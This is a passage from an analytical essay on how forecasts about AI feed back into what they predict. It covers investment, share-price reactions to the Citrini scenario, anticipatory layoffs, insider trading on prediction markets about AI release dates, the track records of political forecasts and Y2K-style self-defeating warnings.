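Companies' AI spending over the next year or two is fairly predictable because they have already signed contracts for much of it. The value of Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun, for example, rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Wachter and Wachter used commitments like these to estimate 2027 spending for each of the five companies before any of them had issued formal guidance for that year. The supply of chips has also grown steadily. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024.

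Even if AI spending is fairly predictable, forecasts of it can be far off. In early February 2026, CommBank's *Wall Street ends sharply down as AI worries weigh* (2026) put that year's expected AI spending by Alphabet and its big rivals at more than $500 billion. By June the five companies' forecasts added up to $755 billion. The two figures may not cover quite the same spending, but the gap is very large for a year that had already begun. Assuming the same growth as in 2025, 69%, would have given $644 billion.

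The nine-month doubling time also gives a rough measure of the loop. Suppose optimism raises the supply of computing power 20% above what it would otherwise have been. At that rate of growth, supply would have risen by 20% in 2.4 months anyway, so a milestone that depended only on computing power would arrive 2.4 months early. If one scenario caused a hundredth of that increase, it would bring the milestone forward by less than a day.

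A loss of confidence across the whole industry could delay progress by years, unlike one more pessimistic report. If the five companies had kept spending at the 2022 level, their 2026 spending would be about a fifth of what they now forecast. A fivefold gap takes about 21 months to close at the current rate, and the true delay would be longer because supply would also have grown more slowly. Forecasts don't explain all of that gap, since some of the spending was a response to demand from paying customers.

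These estimates assume that progress depends on computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and Kaplan noted that outsiders had usually overestimated the number. If algorithms contributed as much growth as chips, the extra 20% of computing power would add only 1.2 months of progress.

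That weakens the link between spending on larger training runs and better AI, but funding still pays for the people who look for better algorithms and the chips they use to test them. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. An extra billion dollars might therefore speed up progress even if every model stayed the same size, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

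### Spending as evidence for the forecast

Investment is also one of the main reasons people give for believing forecasts of powerful AI. Wachter and Wachter treat it as a record of what companies expect. In their model, the amount of equipment a company wants rises in proportion to the equipment's productivity. From the spending planned through 2027, they calculate that productivity in the AI sector must rise by a factor of about 2.7 for the investment to break even.

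The calculation shows what would have to be true for the spending to be worthwhile. If managers are acting sensibly, this is a good guide to what they believe, but it doesn't show that they are right. The calculation is also of little use for predicting later years. The model adds a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two further years, and the extra economic growth by 2030 then ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points, depending on how many jumps occur.

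Sarma and colleagues rate signals of where AI is heading by how consistent and independent they are. They rate capital investment as highly robust and specific predicted dates as weak. But they also argue that optimistic forecasts drive funding, so it is doubtful that investment is independent of forecasts. Suppose a forecast persuades a fund to invest $10 billion, and a second forecaster sees the investment and so predicts an earlier date. The second forecaster has counted the first forecast twice. Investment is better evidence when it follows sales, since customers who renew a subscription have at least tried the product.

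### Known patterns in share prices fade

Share prices already reflect what most investors expect, so someone with a good forecast of AI spending may not make money from it. On 5 February 2026 the Nasdaq, an index heavy in technology shares, fell 1.6% after Alphabet said it might double its capital spending. Alphabet's own shares fell by about half a per cent. Someone who had predicted the spending exactly would still have had to guess whether investors would welcome it.

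The data strongly support the earlier argument that traders erase any stable pattern by trading on it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 company characteristics that published studies had linked to later share returns. For each one, they compared returns during the years the original study covered, between the end of that data and publication, and after publication.

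Returns were 26% lower in the middle period and 58% lower after publication. A pattern that had earned 1% a month in the original study therefore earned about 0.74% before other people could read about it and 0.42% afterwards. Readers can't have caused the first drop, which is roughly what one would expect if some of the original findings were luck. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the pattern and traded on it. Returns held up better where the shares were risky or hard to trade, which fits that explanation because patterns in such shares are expensive to exploit.

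Some AI investors have seen patterns fade too. Citrini Research, an investment research firm that picks shares by theme, reported in *State of the Themes* (Citrini, 2026) that its index had returned over 2.5 times as much as the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, since May 2023. It added that its work had become harder over the past year because share prices reflected more of the hoped-for gains and the remaining ideas were more speculative. This is the firm's account of its own record, but the growing difficulty is what one would expect after many people had copied a successful approach.

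Two releases of Chinese AI models suggest that investors have also begun to react faster. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after people had seen usage figures and outside analyses. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, share prices reacted almost immediately, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). A trader who expected a similar delay after seeing the DeepSeek reaction would have acted too late. However, these are only two cases, and other important news affected prices during both.

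### Trades that set off more trades

Falling share prices can cause further falls even without news. When technology shares were dropping in early February 2026, the analyst Gil Luria told Fortune that the selling "self-perpetuates" because a large enough fall leads other people to sell (*Trillion dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path*, 2026).

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, tried to measure this effect. They used a model that seismologists apply to aftershocks. Some price changes come from outside news, and each change then triggers an average of n more, each of which can trigger others in turn. One piece of news therefore leads to

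1 + n + n² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − n)

price changes in all. If n is 0.3, that is about 1.4 changes, and if n is 0.7 it is about 3.3. The fraction n is also the share of all price changes that earlier ones triggered. At n = 1 the chain would never die out.

In a model fitted to trading in a contract that tracks the S&P 500, outside news accounted for about 70% of price changes in 1998 but less than 30% from 2007 onward. Markets seemed to have become far more reflexive within a decade.

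Later work cast doubt on that conclusion. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, let the influence of each price change last longer and found that n had been close to 1 all along, with no clear rise. Sornette and other colleagues replied that this method counts ordinary variation as feedback. Trading is always busier at some hours than others, and a model that assumes news arrives at a constant rate will attribute the busy hours to chain reactions. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, let the rate of news vary and firmly rejected a value of 1 for n.

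Researchers agree that trades set off other trades, but their estimates of how many depend heavily on the model they use. n measures how quickly one price change follows another, whatever caused the first, so even a perfect estimate of it would not give the feedback strength of a forecast. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) predicts that wider use of AI in trading will make crashes faster and shares more likely to fall together. But its figures for price movements within a day come from its own model, so they illustrate the theory without testing it.

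### The Citrini scenario

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more workers. People who have lost good salaries stop spending and fall behind on their mortgages. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 is 38% below a peak it reached in October 2026.

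The essay's writers called it "a scenario, not a prediction". Kawa's *Software stocks crater as independent research piece details potential AI dystopian scenario* reported that software shares fell sharply on Monday morning, and that the X post linking to the essay had 4.5 million views by eleven o'clock. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the essay to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which many listeners took for news.

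Much else happened that weekend. On Saturday President Trump had raised a new tariff on imports from 10% to 15%. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, explained Monday's losses without mentioning Citrini. Anthropic had announced a tool that finds security flaws in software, and another use of its AI that threatened IBM's business with users of COBOL, an old programming language. A blizzard had also stopped much of New York's air traffic. The table combines figures from Choe, from Nazareth, in *Stocks hit by AI-disruption fears as IBM tumbles*, and from Free Malaysia Today's *Wall Street ends sharply lower amid AI displacement fears and tariff angst* (2026).

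| Shares | Fall on 23 February | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1.0% | tariffs |
| Software fund | 4.8% | Anthropic's announcements, weeks of earlier selling |
| IBM | 13% | Anthropic's COBOL announcement |
| CrowdStrike (security software) | 9.8% | Anthropic's security tool |
| Airlines | 3.8% | the blizzard |
| American Express | over 6.5% | a 3.3% fall in financial shares generally |
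| DoorDash (food delivery) | over 6.5% | none reported |

Tariffs on imported goods don't explain well why software shares did so much worse than the rest of the market. But software shares were already doing badly before Citrini's essay. On 5 February a software share index fell 4.6%, its seventh daily loss in a row. A week later the S&P 500 lost 1.6%, more than on the Monday after the essay, as investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt, according to *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026).

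The best evidence that the essay affected share prices comes from payment and delivery companies. The essay described AI agents that shop for people and avoid card fees, and it flagged American Express among other companies. No product launch that day threatened those companies directly. The essay probably moved their shares by several per cent, but it may well have had little to do with the fall in IBM's.

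*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) compared groups of companies around 24 February and found that the group whose revenue AI most directly threatened lost the most. Investors were apparently distinguishing between businesses rather than selling everything. The test can't isolate the essay's effect, though, because its main window, 23 to 25 February, includes all of Monday's news.

Claudio Irigoyen, an economist at Bank of America, compared the sell-off to a bank run set off by unfounded rumours, in which more than one outcome can sustain itself. *The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes this view alongside warnings that small investors have made the market more sensitive to stories. The comparison fits the shares better than the crisis that the essay described, because a depositor who withdraws money in a run helps to make the bank fail, while a software company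 doesn't lose its customers because its shares have fallen.

A fall in share prices can affect companies through their borrowing. Fortune reported that over four weeks in January and February, the price of $17.7 billion of loans to US technology companies fell to levels that suggest a serious risk of default. A company that has to refinance such a loan may face higher interest and cut jobs as a result. But on the whole, a fall in February 2026 might even make the story less likely to come true, because in the story the market crashes from a euphoric peak in October.

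### Citadel's reply

Two days after the essay appeared, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by Frank Flight, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It pointed out that economists struggle to predict US job growth two months ahead, so a confident account of the labour market in 2028 deserves suspicion. Job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before. The share of people who used AI every day at work was steady, without the sudden rise one would expect before mass replacement of workers.

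Flight also argued that if companies tried to automate office work quickly, their demand for computing power would push up its price and slow the replacement of workers. If AI can do a task for $20 an hour in computing costs and a worker costs $30 an hour, the worker becomes cheaper once the price of computing rises by more than half.

The final argument, from accounting, was that output can't keep rising while total spending collapses, because somebody has to buy what an economy produces. Profits, investment, government spending or exports must make up the difference if wages fall.

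That argument is strong against the prediction that demand will collapse but weaker against the prediction that workers will lose jobs and wages. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, a period that the economist Robert Allen named "Engels' pause". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that some critics raised this precedent. The figures on job advertisements and AI use were good evidence that the crisis had not started by February 2026, but the essay was about the following two years.

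### The autumn sell-off

Share prices fell from an October peak in 2026, as they do in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. The Nasdaq lost 5.5% on 5 November and closed at 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). That puts the record near 27,600, whereas the story has the index above 30,000.

The reasons were nearly the opposite of those in the story. In February investors sold shares in companies that AI might replace, because they feared it would work too well. In November, according to Reuters, they worried about how AI companies would finance themselves, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Scoring the essay only on the date of the peak would give it more credit than it deserves.

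Citrini published *State of the Themes*, subtitled "The End of the Trade (as we know it)", on 4 November, and the Nasdaq had its worst fall of the season the next day. Hardly anyone seems to have blamed Citrini for that fall. The fact that an essay came before a fall proves little about whether it caused the fall, and this applies to February too.

Forecasts did move prices that autumn, though. Duru's *Bracing for a Chaotic 2027 Market* (2026) notes that on 4 December the Nasdaq fell another 2.4%, and AI shares sold off after a report about OpenAI's revenue target. A revenue target is a company's forecast of its own revenue, and investors use it to judge whether the companies building its data centres will get their money back.

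A long slump in share prices could reverse the investment loop. Companies that pay for data centres out of profits can keep building for a while when their shares fall. Those that depend on outside money are more exposed. Oracle, for example, set up a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026 to pay for its next year of building. Existing contracts would delay the effect, so a slump in late 2026 would probably affect mainly the spending of 2028 and later.

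### Hiring before the machine arrives

An employer can act on a forecast of AI long before the AI exists, because hiring is a kind of investment. Suppose a firm spends $60,000 to recruit and train a graduate, who then brings in $30,000 a year more than their salary. The firm needs two years to get its money back. If it expects AI to take over the job after one year, it expects to lose $30,000 by hiring, so it leaves the post empty.

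A forecast that companies will hire fewer graduates can therefore fulfil itself if enough employers believe it. A forecast that AI will be able to do graduates' work does not fulfil itself this way, because hiring fewer graduates does not make AI more capable. Workers also react to forecasts. Albert Edwards, an analyst at Société Générale, said after the Citrini essay that if he were 18 now, he would skip university and become an electrician. If many teenagers did the same, office employers would have fewer applicants in a few years, regardless of what AI could do by then.

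Jobs that AI has taken over and jobs that employers have cancelled because they expect AI to take over look the same in employment figures, but their effects on the workplace should differ. If AI already does the work, the rest of the team should be using it heavily and maintaining output with fewer staff. If the employer cut jobs before AI was doing the work, the remaining staff should be working harder or getting less done, and some firms should end up hiring again.

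On that test, the figures from early 2026 gave little support to the idea that AI was already replacing office workers on a large scale. Citadel Securities showed that daily use at work was flat. Research on Denmark cited by Sarma and colleagues found hardly any effect on the labour market up to early 2024, though AI has improved enormously since then. Rising job advertisements for software engineers also count against the idea that employers are hiring fewer of them on average in anticipation of AI, but there could still be a shift from junior to senior posts.

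The most direct evidence that employers are cutting jobs in anticipation of AI comes from surveying executives. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports that far more executives attributed their job cuts to what they expected from AI than to what it was already doing. But executives have reasons to prefer that answer, since "we are preparing for AI" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people" or "sales are down".

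Even an employer who has tried AI may misjudge how much work it can do. METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. Sarma and colleagues report that the tools made the programmers 19% slower, although they believed they had been 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, so the 19% figure is out of date, but workers may still overestimate how much AI helps them. If they do, a manager who relies on their estimates to plan next year's hiring will overestimate it too.

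Share prices can add to the pressure. On 26 February 2026, four days after the Citrini essay, the payments company Block announced it would cut about 40% of its staff. Its head, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders in a letter that AI tools had changed what it means to run a company, and Block's shares rose nearly 14% the next day. Lichtenberg presents the cuts as a sign that the AI scare was becoming real, but Block could have made the same cuts because Dorsey expected AI to do the work later, or because it simply had too many employees. Whatever the reason, other managers saw that investors would reward a company for cutting jobs and crediting AI. Block's output and rehiring over the next couple of years would be better evidence of what AI could do in February 2026 than Dorsey's letter.

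## Release dates, pauses and laws

A few executives decide when an AI company releases its next model. They know the date before anyone else, can still change it, and can make money by betting on it. A legislature has hundreds of members, but a committee chair or party leader can often stop a bill alone. By contrast, nobody knows tomorrow's weather for certain, and no single investor sets the level of the Nasdaq.

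They can place those bets on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens by a deadline, so a price of 30 cents serves as a forecast of 30%.

### Bets on OpenAI's plans

In December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total, The Information reported.

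In February 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of the story. The data company Unusual Whales had used account age, account history and bet size to flag 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious bets on OpenAI. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 on the right outcome. In November 2023, two days after Sam Altman was ousted as OpenAI's head, another new account bet that he would return. It made over $16,000 and never bet again.

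These patterns look damning, but OpenAI has not disclosed the employee's trades, so outsiders cannot match them to the flagged positions. A full test would also count the new accounts that bet heavily on the wrong date.

Evidence from Google is more direct. In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google security engineer with using internal data to bet on the company's list of the year's top searches. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) puts the profit at $1.2 million. According to the complaint, when the engineer bet that the singer d4vd would be the most-searched person, the market odds implied almost no chance of it. The engineer did not enter a plea at the first hearing.

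### Accurate prices without skilled forecasters

Polymarket's head, Shayne Coplan, used to welcome traders with an edge because they give the market information, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* similarly argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who want to know what will happen. That may be true for people who only read the price, but insider trading is a problem for anyone who treats the market's track record as evidence that outsiders can forecast.

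Suppose a market runs 100 questions about release dates, and half of them turn out "yes". Outsiders know nothing and price every question at 50%. In 40 cases an insider trades on the last day and moves the price to 95% or 5%, always in the right direction. The final prices then have an average Brier score of 0.151, against 0.25 for a constant 50%. That is a skill of about 40%, all of it from the insider trades. The prices from a month earlier would have had no skill.

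Real markets show signs of this where small groups make the decisions. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that 52% of long-shot bets on military questions won. According to Gizmodo, long shots are bets of at least $2,500 at odds below 35%, and the comparable rates were 25% for political markets and about 14% for most markets. If the prices had been right, fewer than 35% of the military bets should have won. But one air strike can settle many contracts at once, so the 52% may be based on few events.

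Outsiders can profit from inside information by copying insiders' bets. In *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, the same group found that professional traders appear to follow likely insiders. Spotting likely insiders takes skill, but it wouldn't help anyone predict a release before the first insider bets on it.

But insiders don't explain all of the markets' accuracy. About 3% of traders were responsible for most of the movement of Polymarket prices towards the right answer, according to research by the economist Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues reported in The Jerusalem Post. The researchers concluded that insider trades were too concentrated in isolated events to account for this, according to a summary on MEXC, a cryptocurrency site. Some of the 3% are presumably just good forecasters. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua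 Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts mentions traders who built county-by-county models of the 2024 US election.

Such people are hard to distinguish from insiders by their results. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened two years of Polymarket trades and found that suspicious ones won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in unusual profit. Profitability was one of their five criteria for suspicion, so part of that win rate comes from how they chose the trades. They acknowledge that some of the patterns could be coincidences.

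### Knowing whether but not when

Polymarket has advertised 90.4% accuracy one month before its questions settle. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, someone who always said "no" would also have been fairly accurate, because 74% of Polymarket's yes-or-no markets had settled as "no" by September 2026.

Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, therefore looked only at events that did happen. One day before the first public report, prices were at least 50% for 56% of 193 unscheduled geopolitical events and for all 51 scheduled central bank decisions on interest rates.

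They also separated two things that a price combines:

price for a deadline = chance that the event happens at all × chance that it comes by the deadline if it happens

"At all" here means by the latest deadline in a set of contracts. A week before the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, traders gave a strike a 20% chance by that date and a 75% chance by the end of the year. They therefore gave a strike that came by the end of the year only a 27% chance (0.20 ÷ 0.75) of coming by 28 February. Across 282 such sets of contracts, only about an eighth of the information in the prices was about timing.

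That finding comes from wars and diplomacy, but it is discouraging for forecasts of AI releases. Hardly anyone doubts that a leading company will release another model, so forecasters have to predict when. On 9 February 2026 Polymarket gave a 56% chance that Anthropic would release Claude 5 by the end of March, according to Mammoth Times' *The “Fennec” Factor* (2026). Orrery's *Will Claude 5 be released by June 30, 2026?* shows that it was still unreleased in April, when traders gave it a 7% chance of release by the end of May. One miss at 56% can't show whether the market was well calibrated, but the lower probability for a later deadline shows how far expectations had moved.

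Insiders also have their largest advantage in timing. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) found that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts with a deadline. Fan and colleagues warn against treating every well-timed profit as evidence of a leak. A small group of accounts seemed to have real skill at timing, but once the current price was known, their trades did not help predict whether an event was days away.

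### Changing the date to win the bet

An insider who bets on a date they already know moves the price closer to the outcome, whereas a manipulator changes the outcome to suit the bet. *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the rules Polymarket published in March 2026 forbid both, including bets based on stolen information or illegal tips and bets by people who can influence the result.

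Someone who bets on an event may also be able to influence it. Prosecutors say a US soldier who bet on the removal of Venezuela's president had helped plan the raid that removed him. The soldier has pleaded not guilty. A candidate for governor of California bet on his own candidacy.

Suppose a prediction market puts the chance of a model's release by Friday at 80%. A manager spends $10,000 on "no" shares at 20 cents each and then asks for one more round of tests. If the launch slips to Monday, the shares pay $50,000. The 80% forecast may have been sound until the manager saw it and had a reason to delay the launch.

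At a price of 95%, "no" shares would cost 5 cents and pay 20 times the stake instead of 5 times. A higher probability on a date therefore lets someone earn more per dollar by betting against it and then making the forecast wrong, so the forecast is slightly self-defeating. The effect is probably tiny for AI releases, because junior employees can rarely delay a launch and senior employees usually have more to lose than these markets can pay.

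Nothing published about the flagged bets on OpenAI's products suggests that anyone changed a launch date to win. It is less clear whether anyone who bet on Altman's return influenced it, since an employee who placed such a bet could also have campaigned for him to come back.

### Will a company pause?

Forecasts of company pauses have hardly any track record. In 2018, the State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, made a related forecast that a major research institution would "go dark" by withholding important work because of geopolitical concerns. The report counted this as a hit, partly because OpenAI had held back its GPT-2 model. That grade was generous, because OpenAI's stated worry was misuse, not geopolitics.

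The word "pause" is ambiguous too. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model extremely good at finding security flaws, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). Anthropic had paused the public release but not the research, so a forecast about a pause has to specify which of the two it covers. Polymarket's contract on Claude 5 did this well by requiring access for the general public and excluding private tests.

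Pauses are probably also strongly reflexive, because a company gives up less by pausing if its rivals pause too. Suppose each of two companies has a 10% chance of pausing if it expects the other to continue, and an 80% chance if it expects the other to pause. A published forecast of either 10% or 80% could then be correct, as in the bank run. An outsider who knew all this still wouldn't know the companies' private test results or what their leaders had said to each other.

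### Technical and political forecasts

Governments debate laws in public, so outsiders have more information about them than about release dates. But Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that AI forecasters have done much worse on politics than on technology. ("Alpha" is an investor's term for beating the market.) Nardo's evidence is *AI 2027* and an earlier essay by its lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021).

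Kokotajlo's essay predicted chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents, and it gave a good estimate of the computing power behind the largest training run of 2024. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological systems, but neither clearly happened. Nardo finds the same pattern in *AI 2027*. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, if somewhat early, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI labs by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

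Nardo lists nine claims from the essay and one specific political miss from *AI 2027*, all chosen after the results were known. Kokotajlo's own review, in Collier's interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), adds cases that fit less neatly. FutureSearch, whose staff helped with the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, also adds such cases.

| | Roughly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
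| Technology and business | chatbots, then agents; high revenue by 2023; AI assistants in 2026 | new chip factories ending the shortage in 2024; agents trained on games such as Diplomacy |
| Politics and culture | a US-China fight over chip exports; Pentagon contracts with a leading AI company | an internet split by ideology; centralised Chinese labs; probably the propaganda surge |

The political predictions count as correct only if read somewhat generously. The essay put the chip restrictions in 2024, but they came in late 2022. In *AI 2027*, people with "AI safety" sympathies also lose influence inside a lab in 2027. FutureSearch compares this to February 2026, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not drop certain limits on the use of its models. A court blocked the label. The two events do resemble each other, but only loosely, and a long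 scenario has many chances to match real events that loosely.

An independent grading offers only weak support for Nardo. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) judged 35 of the essay's claims about 2022–2024 and found 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. The grader spent about an hour on this and based the remark that technical claims did better on "skimming" the list. Accuracy also fell for later years, from 7 of 9 claims fully right for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The propaganda story runs from 2024 to 2026, so the political claims may have done worse partly because they were about later years.

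The State of AI Report has a larger sample. By the verdicts in its 2026 edition, with half credit for partial hits, its research and policy forecasts each scored 64% and its geopolitics forecasts scored 43%. Policy and geopolitics had only seven forecasts each, so changing one miss to a hit would raise either score by 14 points.

Five of the settled forecasts, all listed in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, concern the regulation of AI or of AI companies:

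| Year made | Forecast for the following year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A US, UK or EU politician backs regulating advanced AI labs like biosafety labs | Miss |
| 2023 | Global AI governance makes little progress beyond voluntary commitments | Hit |
| 2023 | US or UK competition authorities investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI | Hit |
| 2024 | The EU's early enforcement of its AI Act is softer than expected | Partial |
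| 2025 | Trump bans state AI laws by executive order, and the Supreme Court strikes the order down | Partial |

One of the two hits is essentially a forecast of "no change". The last forecast earned half credit because President Trump issued an order against state AI laws, but the Supreme Court part did not happen. None of the five forecasts came with a probability, so they have no Brier scores.

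On this evidence Nardo may be right about geopolitics and culture, but the case for ordinary policy is much weaker.

### What the calendar gives away

Some political outcomes are easy to predict because procedure limits what can happen. In recent US Congresses, only 1–2% of bills have become law on their own. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which was law by 4 December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and unfinished bills lapse with it. In early December, a forecaster could safely have given a very low probability that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model, would pass by 3 January.

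Giving every bill the same low chance of passing can earn an excellent score without showing any skill. If 2 of 100 bills pass, a constant forecast of 2% earns a Brier score of 0.0196. A forecaster who gives ten bills a 20% chance and the rest 0% scores 0.016 if both successful bills are among the ten. The scores differ by only 0.0036, but the second forecast has a skill of 18% relative to the first and is much more useful to a company that has to prepare for new rules.

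The wording of questions about laws matters too, because legislators often put the text of a failed bill into a larger one. "Will the MONITOR Act pass?" can therefore settle as "no" in a year when Congress adopts the bill's main idea.

Legal deadlines help with forecasts for later dates. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, one of the three proposals, would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it by 1 January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028. A forecaster can therefore rule out large effects on 2027 models, except through companies preparing early.

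Voluntary deadlines are weaker than legal ones. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The date gives forecasters a time to check and the companies a reason to have something to announce, but it is much less useful for predicting how independent the auditors will be. It is fairly easy to forecast whether all six will name an auditor by the deadline, but hard to forecast whether an audit will delay a release in 2027.

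A fixed date alone doesn't make an event predictable, since close elections have fixed dates too. Traders predicted central bank decisions so well partly because central banks usually signal their plans in advance and prefer not to surprise markets. When traders firmly expect an interest rate cut, their expectation gives the bank a small reason to make one. This self-fulfilling feedback makes the forecasts more accurate.

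### Do officials react, or is politics just hard?

Officials' reactions probably don't explain the political misses in *What 2026 Looks Like*, although political forecasts could fail because officials read them and change course. Kokotajlo wrote the piece at a weekend workshop in 2021. It predicted that religious groups would build their own internet, and it is very unlikely to be the reason they didn't.

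The general expectation is harder to dismiss. Collier points out that in 2021 even people who were sceptical of AI worried about misinformation, and such a widespread fear could have led to precautions. But Kokotajlo suggests that the propaganda forecast missed instead because technology companies became less willing to take political sides openly. Kokotajlo is also unsure how badly it missed, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

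Powerful people read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance, who told the columnist Ross Douthat so in 2025. But its clearest political error was about China's leaders, who kept the country's AI labs separate, and there is no sign that they did so because of an American scenario.

Ordinary forecasting difficulties seem to explain most of the record. As Nardo notes, no trend line can predict how Democrats will come to think about AI risk or whether the US and China will negotiate. A forecast can also be roughly right about an event but wrong about its date. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the US-China trade war within a year. The prediction was wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls.

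An experiment could separate the two explanations. American states consider hundreds of AI bills a year, so researchers could forecast the fate of many of them, publish a random half of the forecasts and keep the other half sealed. If publication cut the share of bills that pass from 10% to 2%, about 130 bills in each group would usually be enough to show it. If it cut the share only from 10% to 8%, researchers would need more than 3,000 in each. The experiment could therefore detect strong reactions to forecasts but would probably miss weak ones, and it would not cover a one-off decision such as a treaty with China.

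## Warnings of harm and the precautions they cause

People who warn of a disaster usually hope that someone will prevent it. In the Bible, Jonah foretells the destruction of Nineveh, the inhabitants repent, and the city survives. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, gives a modern example in which a teacher warns a student that they will probably fail a test, so the student works harder and passes. The warning may have been correct when the teacher gave it, but it now looks like a mistake, and other students may ignore the next one.

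The usual scores also penalize the teacher for a warning that works. Suppose 100 students each have a 70% chance of failing, and the teacher tells them so. They study, and the chance falls to 20%. The teacher's forecasts then have an expected Brier score of 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% to everyone. Forecasts of 20% would have scored 0.16 if the students had studied just as much, but students who heard "20%" might not have studied.

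The economist Alex Tabarrok has argued that politicians may spend too little on precautions because voters see what the precautions cost but not the disasters they prevent. Levmore accepts that this can happen but doubts that it usually does. A politician who ignores a danger can lose office when it strikes, and people sometimes value the precaution for its own sake, as a student may be glad to have learned the material.

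Levmore's remedy is a two-step prediction: the teacher says the student will probably fail without more study, but will probably pass after 50 hours of it. The student's decision to study can't refute this prediction. However, only one of the two conditions can be met, so a bad two-step prediction is also hard to expose, and a plain prediction of failure probably does more to make people act. A secret prediction would test the teacher's skill more fairly, but it wouldn't help the student.

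### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so people feared they would read "00" as 1900 and fail on 1 January 2000. Americans spent an estimated $100 billion on checks and repairs. The date passed with hundreds of reported faults, such as late Medicare payments and double billing by some credit card companies, but no serious disruption. Either the repairs prompted by the warnings had prevented it or the danger had been small all along.

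In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged the Y2K spending necessary. Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money was wasted, and that fixing faults as they appeared would have been enough for most systems.

Quiggin's best evidence comes from places that prepared much less. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. In November a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The Senate committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, had warned in March of a "high probability of economic impact" in parts of Latin America, Africa and Asia, according to a Washington Post report reposted by the Co-Intelligence Institute. None of these places suffered major failures, and precautions are a weaker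 explanation for that because they had taken fewer of them.

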